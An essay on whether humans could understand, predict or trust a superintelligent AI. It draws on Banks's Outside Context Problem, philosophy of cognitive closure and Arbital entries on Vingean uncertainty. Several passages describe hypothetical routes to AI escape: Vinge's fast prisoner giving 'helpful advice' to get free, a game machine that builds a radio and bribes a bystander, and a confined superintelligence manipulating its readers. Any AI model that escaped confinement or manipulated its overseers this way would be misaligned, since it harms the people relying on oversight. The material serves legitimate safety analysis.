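# Outside Context Problems: how people can relate to a mind they cannot understand

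## What an Outside Context Problem is, and what it means for a mind to be beyond understanding

An Outside Context Problem is a problem that a society could not have considered beforehand, because it lacked the concepts to do so. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks introduced the phrase in *Excession* (1996), part of his science-fiction series about an interstellar society called the Culture. Banks writes that most civilisations meet such a problem just once, "rather in the same way a sentence encountered a full stop". Outside fiction, the phrase also fits the arrival of an agent, above all a superintelligent AI, whose perceptions, ideas and motives are beyond human understanding.

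Banks illustrates the idea with a tribe on a large, fertile island. The tribe has tamed the land and invented the wheel or writing, its neighbours are friendly or enslaved, and it spends its surplus on temples. Then an iron ship without sails steams into the bay. Men with guns come ashore and tell the islanders that they are now subjects of an emperor who expects taxes, and that some holy men want to speak to the local priests. Part of the inspiration was *Civilization*, a computer game in which players build an empire from prehistory. Reactor's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (2015) quotes an interview in which Banks recalled playing the game and watching a battleship bear down on wooden sailing ships.

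In the novel, the Minds, the superintelligent and mostly benevolent AIs that look after the Culture, are in the islanders' position. A perfectly black sphere appears at the edge of Culture space. It seems to be older than the universe and resists every attempt to probe it. Some of the Minds use it to lure the Affront, a cruel rival society, into a war. Another Mind, the *Sleeper Service*, sends 80,000 remote-controlled warships towards the sphere, which responds with a wave of destructive energy. The wave stops only when the *Sleeper Service*, in desperation, transmits a complete copy of its own mind into the sphere. The sphere then vanishes. The epilogue reveals that it was a sentient being that served as a bridge for travellers between universes, and that it had judged the civilisations it met to be unready for what lay beyond.

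In SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, Banks described the universes of the Culture books as nested like the layers of an onion. He described the sphere as a symptom of something that can travel between the layers, which the Culture cannot do. The Minds knew enough physics to guess at what the object might make possible, but they could not work out what it wanted.

### An unforeseen event and an incomprehensible agent

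Banks's phrase covers two different things, an event that nobody foresaw and an agent that nobody can understand even after it arrives. The steamship is mainly an unforeseen event. Its crew are humans who want land, money and converts, and the islanders can eventually learn their language and find out what they want, as people did in real colonial encounters. The black sphere remains impossible to understand however long anyone studies it.

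A problem can be unforeseen or beyond understanding without being both. A comet strike would surprise a people without astronomy, but survivors who studied the subject could come to understand it completely. AI is closer to the reverse case, since people have discussed superhuman machines for decades but might not be able to understand one. When the interviewer in SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks* asked where humanity's next Outside Context Problem would come from, Banks mentioned a comet, a sentient Internet and contact with aliens, then said it would almost certainly be none of these but "a complete surprise". On that strict reading, a superintelligent AI would not qualify, because people have already anticipated it.

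A mind that people have named in advance may still be one that nobody can understand, because having a name for something is only a small part of understanding it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the idea of superhuman intelligence to become commonplace before such an intelligence arrived, but thought its arrival might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown".

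Such an agent would be hard to understand because of its sapience, the capacity to reason, judge and act on reasons. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguish sapience from sentience, the capacity to feel, for example to suffer pain. They describe a common view that many animals are sentient but only human beings are sapient. Whether an AI feels anything matters for how people ought to treat it, but much less for whether they can follow its reasoning.

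A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all kinds of thinking. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good inferred that such a machine could design better machines, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

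Alignment means making an AI act as the people it serves want or would approve of. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of superintelligence and legal personality, distinguishes alignment from control. Alignment concerns whether the system's goals stay consistent with human values, and control concerns whether people could contain the system or switch it off. Fully solving the alignment problem may not be the only outcome worth having. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also considers what it would mean to avoid or handle the problem for full-blown superintelligences. Understanding an AI is separate from both aligning and controlling it. A kind owner is fairly well aligned with their dog, but the dog has very little control over the owner and almost no idea what the owner does all day.

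### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge called a mind of human quality that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Even such a mind would be formidable. In his example, jailers who think a million times more slowly than you have confined you to your house, with only limited access to outside data. Vinge argues that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

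"Strong superhumanity" would be more than faster thinking. Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. At the jailers' rate of a million to one, those thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. On this view, the extra time would not give the dog human insight, because the limit comes from how its mind is built. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The example appeals to intuition, since nobody has run the experiment, and Vinge concedes that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like.

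Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar distinction. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one of its chapters, describes his three kinds of superintelligence: a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines this last kind as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Like Vinge, Bostrom explains it by the difference between humans and other animals.

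A speed superintelligence would produce far more reasoning than anyone could read, but a person could have written any single page of it, so an inspector could pick a page at random and follow it. With a quality superintelligence, this spot check might fail, because even one page could be too hard to understand.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this distinction. First, the forms may not stay separate. On Bostrom's account, each could eventually bring about the others, so an AI that is only fast today might use its speed to design one that is better in quality. Second, quality may be nothing more than speed. A person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited patience could carry out every step of any computer program, and so of any AI that runs on a computer. This seems to imply that such an AI is beyond people only in the time it takes. But carrying out the steps is not the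 same as understanding them. A clerk could work through all the arithmetic of a chess program and never learn why the move was good.

Still, the doubt shows a weakness in the comparison with dogs, since no dog can follow written instructions at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a person who watches them can learn to do both. If this general ability to learn has no limit, the gap between people and a superintelligence is not like the gap between dogs and people.

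### Four parts of the comprehension gap

The comprehension gap is everything a stronger mind perceives, thinks and wants that a weaker mind cannot grasp. It has at least four parts, all present in an ordinary visit to the vet.

The vet takes an X-ray and sees a tumour that the dog cannot see. This is a gap in perception, and such gaps do not always favour the cleverer party. Unlike the vet, the dog can smell which animals sat in the waiting room that morning.

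If someone showed the dog the X-ray, it would see grey patches. It has no concept of a tumour, or of a cell, which it would need to form one, and better eyesight would not give it either concept.

Dogs can tell a friendly person from an angry one, but they can't understand a motive that depends on a prognosis. An owner hands the dog to a stranger with a needle because the owner wants it to be alive in three years, but what the dog observes is consistent with betrayal.

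The last part concerns the actions open to each side. The owner arranged the operation by telephone and an insurer paid for it. To prevent it, the dog would have had to interfere with the call, but nothing in a dog's experience connects telephone calls with needles. A weaker party may know that it is in a conflict and still defend itself against the wrong actions.

An AI can also have some of these parts without the others. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) sort the ways people describe AI as alien. A system may have capabilities that people can still recognise as superhuman. It may have goals that conflict with human intentions but that anyone could state in a sentence. It may produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. None of these requires a concept that people cannot form.

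Pierucci and colleagues then consider a stronger possibility, that a language model may use internal distinctions for which there is no adequate human concept. Their literary example is Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists study the shapes that a sentient ocean forms but never learn what role the shapes play in its thinking. The scientists can observe plenty, but they don't understand the ocean's concepts or motives.

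The four parts do not matter equally to the weaker party. What happens to a dog depends mostly on its owner's motives and the actions available for pursuing them. The dog can do without knowing anatomy or what a tumour is if its owner is kind, and that knowledge would help it little if its owner were cruel.

### Three strengths of "cannot understand"

When people say they cannot understand a mind, they may mean only that they do not understand it yet. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first dismissed one of its moves in the second game as a mistake, but they later saw that the move had decided the game.

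The statement may also mean that people could not understand the mind in the time available. An explanation exists, and a person could follow each step of it, but reading it all would take several lifetimes, or longer than they have before a decision is due. In its strongest form, the statement means that people could not understand the mind however long they had, because they cannot form the concepts that the explanation requires. Philosophers call this permanent inability cognitive closure.

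*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) defines understanding a move as breaking it into a chain of steps, each satisfying K ≤ B_human, where K is the step's complexity and B_human is the most complexity a human mind can handle. This definition helps distinguish three cases. If a manageable chain exists but nobody has found it, people do not understand the move yet. If every chain is too long to work through, they cannot understand it in practical time. If no chain exists, they cannot understand it even in principle. The paper argues that some strategies of a much stronger system would have no chain, and that people could then check that the system had succeeded without ever knowing how.

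Its main empirical support for this is the AlphaGo move, which fits poorly because experts later came to see the move's value. The case therefore belongs under "not yet". The argument also concerns a fixed observer, and people with instruments, notation and colleagues are not quite fixed, just as Vinge's dog would not be after the rewiring.

Even if understanding a mind were impossible in principle, people could still learn something about it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation inside a model from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of internal activity, measure when it occurs, alter it and record how the model's behaviour changes, yet be unable to say what the pattern represents. Pierucci and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether trained models contain patterns that can never be interpreted.

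Arguments about AI can shift between these strengths of claim, usually from weaker to stronger. Evidence that people do not yet understand a system is not evidence that they never could. The following sections sort each claim by the strength that its evidence supports.

### What would count as a bridge

To narrow the gap between a stronger mind and a weaker one, communication would have to give the weaker mind something it could use unaided to predict what comes next, check a claim or refuse an offer for a good reason. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) observes that a model can produce an explanation in fluent English that may persuade its reader without teaching them anything. A better test than persuasion is whether the person can handle a new case without the machine. By that standard, a dog that learns the word "walk" has gained something, since it can now predict the next ten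 minutes, although it has no idea why walks happen at six.

Institutions could leave the gap in understanding as it is if they made it tolerable. *Automation Without Understanding* describes a "first-contact problem" that exists even without superintelligence, because organisations already delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. When a recommendation has serious consequences, someone must be able to ask what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, how it might still fail, and whether it answered the question people asked. Presumably that person also needs the power to act on the answers.

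The difficulty is power. *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that licences, liability and sanctions all presume that a state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee and neutralise any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate the people in charge. Laws against cruelty protect dogs, which don't understand them, but to the extent that these laws work, they work because humans enforce them against other humans, who are their equals. An institution meant to protect people from a superintelligence would need an enforcer of comparable strength, or the superintelligence would need its own reason to follow the rules.

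## Philosophical arguments: could there be thoughts that people are unable to have?

Philosophers disagree about whether human thought is subject to cognitive closure, a permanent limit on what people can understand, and some doubt that the idea makes sense. Most of these philosophers were thinking of children, animals or foreign languages, and only a few of AI.

### The case for permanent limits

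The philosopher Colin McGinn gives the standard definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Closure varies between kinds of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and a person may grasp what a monkey cannot. Closure doesn't affect what exists. Electrons are real even though monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of one.

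McGinn shows how a mind's design could limit what it can think by imagining a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. The creature could notice that wood burns and stone does not, and wonder why, but it could not understand the answer because it could never think about atoms. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky used the word "mysteries" for questions that systematically elude human minds in this way, and "problems" for those that human minds can in principle solve.

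A creature may also be unable to think of the question. The physicist David Wolpert (2022) gives the example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of any question. In an excerpt from a version of the essay published by the Santa Fe Institute, he describes his dog, which can fetch a ball but probably cannot imagine that its food can was once rock, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines that were once rock too. Wolpert wonders whether the dog could know that such ideas exist, and whether people are in the same position with other ideas.

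Mathematics has carried physicists well past what they can picture, but Wolpert doubts that it frees people from the limits of their language. Mathematics, like language, consists of finite strings of symbols, and it may share the limits of the language in which people write it. One certain limit is that almost all real numbers have no description in any given language. Anyone could in principle list all the finite strings of an alphabet in order of length, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number. This limit applies to every mind that works with finite strings, including any AI that runs on a digital computer, so it does not create a gap between people and a superintelligence.

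The best-known example of a closed thought comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. Rao explains in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that the question is what being a bat is like for the bat, not what it would be like for you. A helmet that turned sonar into pressure on your scalp would give you only a slight feel for it. Rao adds that a person might come near to a salamander's experience, but a salamander could never experience what it is like to be a person, because its brain is simpler.

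These are gaps in what a creature can feel, and they matter less here than gaps in reasoning. A biologist who will never know how sonar feels can still work out what a bat is hunting and where it will turn. McGinn argues that a gap in feeling could also limit scientific understanding. A complete theory of how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to mention those experiences, so people who cannot grasp them could not fully understand the theory. But they could predict the bat's behavior without a theory of its consciousness.

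Nagel's later example is about reasoning. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, reports it from a chapter of Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people keep a mental age of nine all their lives, and other adults can conceive of things that they never will. Nagel imagines a further group whose minds are as far above those adults as the adults are above the permanent nine-year-olds. The argument can go into four steps:

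1. Some truths are permanently beyond people who stay at a mental age of nine.
2. Those truths would still be true if nobody could understand them.
3. Nothing guarantees that ordinary adults are free of limits of the same kind.
4. So there may be truths that no ordinary adult could ever understand.

This is better evidence than the example of the dog, because it compares people with other people, who share a language and most of their lives. Its weak point is the claim that adults have no guarantee of being able to understand everything. Perhaps a mind that develops past a certain stage can learn anything, and most adults have passed that stage while the nine-year-olds have not. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that such truths may exist.

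McGinn goes further and tries to identify something people cannot understand. He argues that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people are unable to grasp it. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, and McGinn thinks that studying the brain will not show this either. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is suggestive but far from conclusive. John Locke believed that the true science of matter would always be out of human reach, and McGinn grants that Locke now looks wrong. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn's thesis is an intuition, as McGinn himself acknowledges, and so has no premises for a critic to refute.

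A more useful objection distinguishes two senses of "understanding". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that people might represent the correct answer to a question without being able to grasp it psychologically. Physicists are arguably in this position with quantum theory. They use it to make extremely accurate predictions but disagree about what the world must be like for it to be true. McGinn argues that the true theory of consciousness is inaccessible in principle, but Vlerick and Boudry think his reasons support only the weaker claim that it would never feel intelligible. People could similarly have a correct description of a superintelligence's plan, and test parts of it, without ever seeing why the plan makes sense.

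### Davidson: would an untranslatable mind make sense?

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody can give a clear meaning to the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which someone makes sense of experience. Davidson treats having a scheme as having a language, so people who speak different languages share a scheme if someone can translate between them. His main argument is roughly this:

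1. A wholly alien scheme would be a language whose sentences are largely true but which nobody could translate into a human language.
2. People have no grasp of what makes sentences true apart from translating them into a language they know.
3. So they cannot make sense of a language that is largely true and untranslatable.
4. So they cannot make sense of a wholly alien scheme.

The claim about truth draws on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. A satisfactory theory of truth for German, stated in English, must yield sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". Here, "snow is white" translates the quoted German. If nobody can translate an alien sentence, nobody can complete a sentence of this kind about it.

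Davidson also considers languages that people could translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. You would probably conclude that the friend uses the word "yawl" differently, not that the friend cannot see where the masts are. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this. Interpreters have to assume that a speaker is right about most things, because otherwise they could not begin to work out what the words mean. So an interpreter could never find that a speaker's concepts or beliefs were radically different. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, explains that for Davidson the contents of beliefs depend on what causes them, which also limits how far one speaker's beliefs can differ from another's.

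A go-between would not help. Davidson imagines that people can translate Saturnian but cannot translate Plutonian directly, and that Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how people would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian said so, people would have reason to doubt their own translation of Saturnian. The same doubt would arise if one AI offered to explain the thoughts of a cleverer one.

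Davidson's argument depends on whether truth makes sense without translation. Tarski's test concerns how people can state a theory of truth for a language, and it seems a large step from there to what sentences can be true. People who never developed past a mental age of nine could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that they could express everything. Nagel makes a related objection and calls Davidson an idealist, someone who holds that only what people could conceive of can exist. Edward replies that Nagel never answers the appeal to Tarski and so has not justified calling Davidson an idealist.

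Edward uses a game of chess to reconcile the two philosophers in a different way. A player resigns, and a child who knows the rules asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board. The child understands every word and every piece but cannot follow the explanation, and further tests show that the child can manage only simple positions. The child has all the necessary concepts but cannot understand what they mean in combination in this case.

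So even if Davidson is right, and every thought a superintelligence has could be put into English, people might be unable to follow the English. His argument rules out a mind with nothing in common with ours, or at least our recognising one, but not a mind whose thoughts we can't follow. Still, perhaps the chess pupil only needs more time, a notebook and smaller steps.

### Deutsch: are people universal explainers?

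The physicist David Deutsch thinks this kind of help is always enough for human beings. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if people lack speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they long have with pencil and paper. If the suggestion is that they lack something else, he sees no difference between it and a belief in the supernatural. He claims that people can explain anything that can be explained, and that an AI would be the same sort of universal explainer. He also told the podcast Conversations with Tyler that the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever understand it fully.

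Many people who defend this position rest it on the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, and so is universal too.
3. A universal mind can understand whatever any other mind can, except where speed or memory falls short.
4. Tools can make up for a lack of speed or memory.
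5. So no thought that an AI has is permanently beyond people.

This argument fails because a person can run a program without understanding it. The clerk described earlier, who works through a chess program's arithmetic, need not learn why the move was good. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls knowing enough arithmetic in kindergarten to have learned the rules of Boolean logic, and so to have performed any operation that a computer performs. But the child would have had no idea what the operations were for. After forgetting one, the child could not have worked it out again and might not have noticed that it was missing. This suggests that a reasonable test of whether someone understands a procedure is whether they can repair it.

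If universality were enough, understanding would also be far too common. Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, argues that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple does computations as sophisticated as a human brain's. His examples include swirling patterns in nature. Nobody thinks a swirl of gas understands quantum theory, so a mind that understands it must have more than the ability to compute.

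Deutsch may agree. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes that he treats the universality of computers and the universality of explainers separately, which he would hardly need to do if they were the same. Separating them answers the objection, but it also means that he cannot use computer science to support his claim. His main remaining evidence is that people have repeatedly explained things that once looked hopeless. That record is impressive, but it cannot include things that people are unable to think of, because, as a later comment in the same discussion argues against Deutsch, they would not know to count them.

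People in online debates often object by asking at what IQ people become universal explainers. If the ability is all or nothing, there must be a threshold, and someone slightly below it would be unable to learn things that someone slightly above it could. If the ability comes in degrees, some other mind might have more of it than any human does. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer put a version of this objection to Deutsch, citing a national literacy survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level. The interviewer described that level as being unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a deposit slip, then asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and whether the theory of universal explainers fails if they could not.

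The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because literacy tests measure what people have learned, which is a poor guide to what they could learn with good teaching and a reason to try. The idea of a threshold is not absurd either. Computing has one, which some very simple machines reach. They can run every program, so adding parts does not enable them to run more. Still, the objection forces Deutsch to say whether people whose brains stopped developing early are universal explainers. If they are, being one means much less than it seems to. If they are not, universality depends on the condition of the brain, and someone has to show that a healthy human brain is sufficient for it.

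### Minsky: would scarcity give every mind the same ideas?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reached a hopeful conclusion by another route. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people would be able to talk with beings from other planets because the two would think alike in important ways:

1. Every problem solver has limited time, space and materials.
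2. To manage with limited means, a mind needs ideas of things, causes, goals and costs.
3. The simplest ideas that do this work are few, so any mind that searches for long enough will find the same ones.
4. So any intelligence will share some basic ideas with people, and they can start a conversation from those.

Minsky had some evidence that simple ideas are few. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined several thousand of the simplest possible computing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same kind of counting. Minsky reasoned that if even a blind search through tiny machines keeps finding arithmetic, an alien mind would find it too.

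Minsky's starting point, scarcity, largely holds for AI, because an AI has limited memory and computing time. Scarcity may not shape an AI as it shapes an animal, however. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that evolution did not shape AI, that AI lacks the needs all living things share, and that its goals come from its makers. Even where scarcity does lead to shared ideas, those ideas are too few for people to understand everything such a mind thinks. Dogs also live with scarcity and share with their owners some idea of food, places, companions and danger, but they cannot understand mortgages. Minsky himself restricted the argument to minds that are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. He thought that people might be unable to sympathise with what aliens cared about past that stage.

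### Strange intelligence: is there one ladder of minds?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Most of the comparisons so far, including Vinge's sped-up dog, assume such a scale, with dogs below people and a superintelligence above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other. Someone could invent a formula that gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

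Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence more familiar the more it resembles human intelligence, and stranger the less it does. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, as people do. AI is stranger than either. It can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within one subject. Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such uneven systems and think they are much more likely than a system that beats people at virtually everything.

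Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier mislabels it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of such images that people cannot see. On that reading, the classifier is following a real pattern, although many critics took its errors as proof that it had understood nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody treats that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

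If this is right, a machine could be very hard to understand without being superior to people overall, and each could have thoughts that the other cannot. It would therefore be a mistake to ask only how far above people a machine is. This also weakens the argument from dogs, because the difference between people and a machine built on different principles may be unlike an owner's advantage over a dog.

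Two minds with different strengths have no natural order, but a mind that did better than people at every task would rank above them however anyone weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to think such a mind is unlikely as long as AI's design differs from the brain's, but they do not show that it is impossible.

### Alien content: could an AI mean something that people cannot?

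Cappelen and Dever (2024) ask what the outputs of an AI might mean in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. The content of a word or a mental state is what it means or represents, and content is alien if people have nothing that matches it. In one example, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data, and finds the crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might be a cause that fits no human category, in which case people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

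The factor is still a category, and people know what categories are, but Cappelen and Dever also give a stranger example. An AI makes maps and is free to improve its own methods. Over time it abandons ordinary geometry, mixes spatial relations with political ones, and lets the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually people might not recognise the result as a map. Fluent English would not prove that a system's content was familiar, since the system could use human words to express something else.

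They have two answers to Davidson. First, people might recognise that an AI was sorting objects into groups even if none of their own concepts sorted the objects in the same way. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation requires a speaker with beliefs and desires. An AI might have neither, in which case the method may not apply, and people could not infer from its failure whether the AI's outputs mean anything.

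Alien content need not be closed to people forever. They could find a human concept that resembles or overlaps with the alien one, or they could adopt the alien concept itself. Introducing the word "gloobish" for whatever makes the system's red light flash would give them only a label, because they would still need the machine to tell them which things were gloobish. To acquire the concept, they would have to use the word for the property itself, perhaps after seeing enough examples. If they succeeded, the content would have been alien only temporarily. Of Cappelen and Dever's two examples, only the maps look like a serious candidate for content that people could never grasp. Pierucci and colleagues' xeno-representations, distinctions inside a model for which people have no adequate concept, also raise the question of whether people could ever acquire the missing concepts.

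Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful about communication. They disagree with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, people could not understand it, because lions have bodies and appetites and keep track of objects much as people do. An AI resembles a person less than a lion does in those respects but more in others, since people build these systems for human purposes, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones. How much that helps would depend on the system.

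### How far argument can go

Argument can settle whether permanent closure is a coherent idea, and it very probably is. The chess pupil's limit involves no contradiction, and nothing in its description restricts it to children. But coherence doesn't show that any AI has, or ever will have, thoughts that people could never follow. That depends on facts about the AI and about human learning.

Those facts will be hard to establish, because nobody can give a clear example of a thought that people are unable to have. Anyone who understood the example would have had the thought. The evidence has to be indirect. As in the chess players' tests of the child, a teacher could explain the idea as well as possible and then see whether the learner can apply it to new cases alone. Success would show that people were able to learn the idea all along, but failure would be less conclusive, because a better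 teacher might still succeed.

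## Philosophical arguments: can a mind be predicted or trusted without being understood?

A club chess player facing a master can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. Most patients trust their doctor enough to take medicines whose workings they could not explain. People might likewise predict the results of a superintelligence's actions, or trust it, even if they could never follow its thoughts.

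### Predicting the result but not the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves but able to predict something about their outcome. It is named after Vinge, who tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that nobody else could write it either.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they cannot have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

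Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, put a number on such a prediction. If your opponent's rating is D points higher than yours, your expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A club player rated 1600 who meets a master rated 2400 faces a gap of 800 points, so E = 1/(1 + 10²) = 1/101, or about 0.01. Over a hundred games the club player should expect about one point, perhaps from a single win or two draws. The club player can work this out before the first game, yet cannot name the moves that will win it for the master.

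The prediction that Deep Blue will win does not come from adding up guesses about single moves. In a thought experiment from Arbital's entry, you give a probability to every move that Deep Blue could make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

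*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting some of them. For example, any competent chess player can foresee that a master will take an undefended queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

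The Elo forecast also assumes that both players want to win. Suppose the club player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the master wants to lose, and that a master who wanted to lose would manage it 99 times in 100. The club player's expected score is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.11, roughly eleven times the original figure. Making the master stronger would barely change this, because almost all of the 0.11 comes from the doubt about motive. Chess players seldom have to worry about an opponent's motive, but people dealing with a superintelligence would need to know its motive above all.

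Arbital suggests inferring a motive from results. If an agent's past actions have all led to one kind of outcome, that outcome may be its goal, and people can expect its future actions to lead there too. Some predictions do not require knowing the goal. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom's similar prediction that a superintelligence would colonise space at a large fraction of the speed of light. These predictions are plausible because almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials. But because they apply to almost any goal, people cannot use them to work out whether a particular superintelligence would leave any energy or materials for humans.

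### Options that nobody can list

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily contain it away from the board, knowing that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

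A more capable agent might also have options outside the game. *Real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that the rules do not mention, such as drugging the opponent, bribing the referees and moving pieces when nobody is looking. *Rich domain* calls a field of action rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Noughts and crosses on paper meets neither condition, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw against any opponent. But a machine that plays it exists in the physical world, and in Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* such a machine turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

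In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody then knew the facts about pressure and electricity that explain why it works.

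The air conditioner example shows only that people may not understand a strategy yet, since a patient teacher could have explained an air conditioner to the eleventh-century householder. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to people even afterwards, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. But the weaker claim is enough to matter for defence, because people cannot block a strategy they do not recognise in time, even if they could have learned to understand it later.

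One reason to expect such strategies is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. But people do understand some fields very well. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of chemistry, where people have good reason to believe that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. This knowledge protects people only against plans that depend on chemistry. Human psychology is much less well understood, and a superintelligence confined to a computer could still influence the people who read its messages.

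Uncontainability also makes the danger hard to study formally. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a mathematical model would need to test the argument that extreme optimisation of almost any goal would cause human extinction. One way for an AI to escape restrictions is to do something its designers did not foresee, so a model that tests this route has to allow for dynamics the designers did not know about. But a rigorous proof requires experts to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal, and a model simple enough for that may be too simple to include those unknown dynamics.

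### When good behaviour does not carry over

Arbital's *Context disaster* defines its title as a case in which good behaviour during development does not lead to good results once the AI is more capable. This can happen even if developers take the obvious precaution of testing an AI while it is weak and releasing it only if it behaves well. If you draw a hundred good apples at random from one barrel, you have statistical evidence about the rest of that barrel, but you know about a second barrel only to the extent that it resembles the first. Likewise, tests of a weak AI are evidence about a strong one only to the extent that the two are alike.

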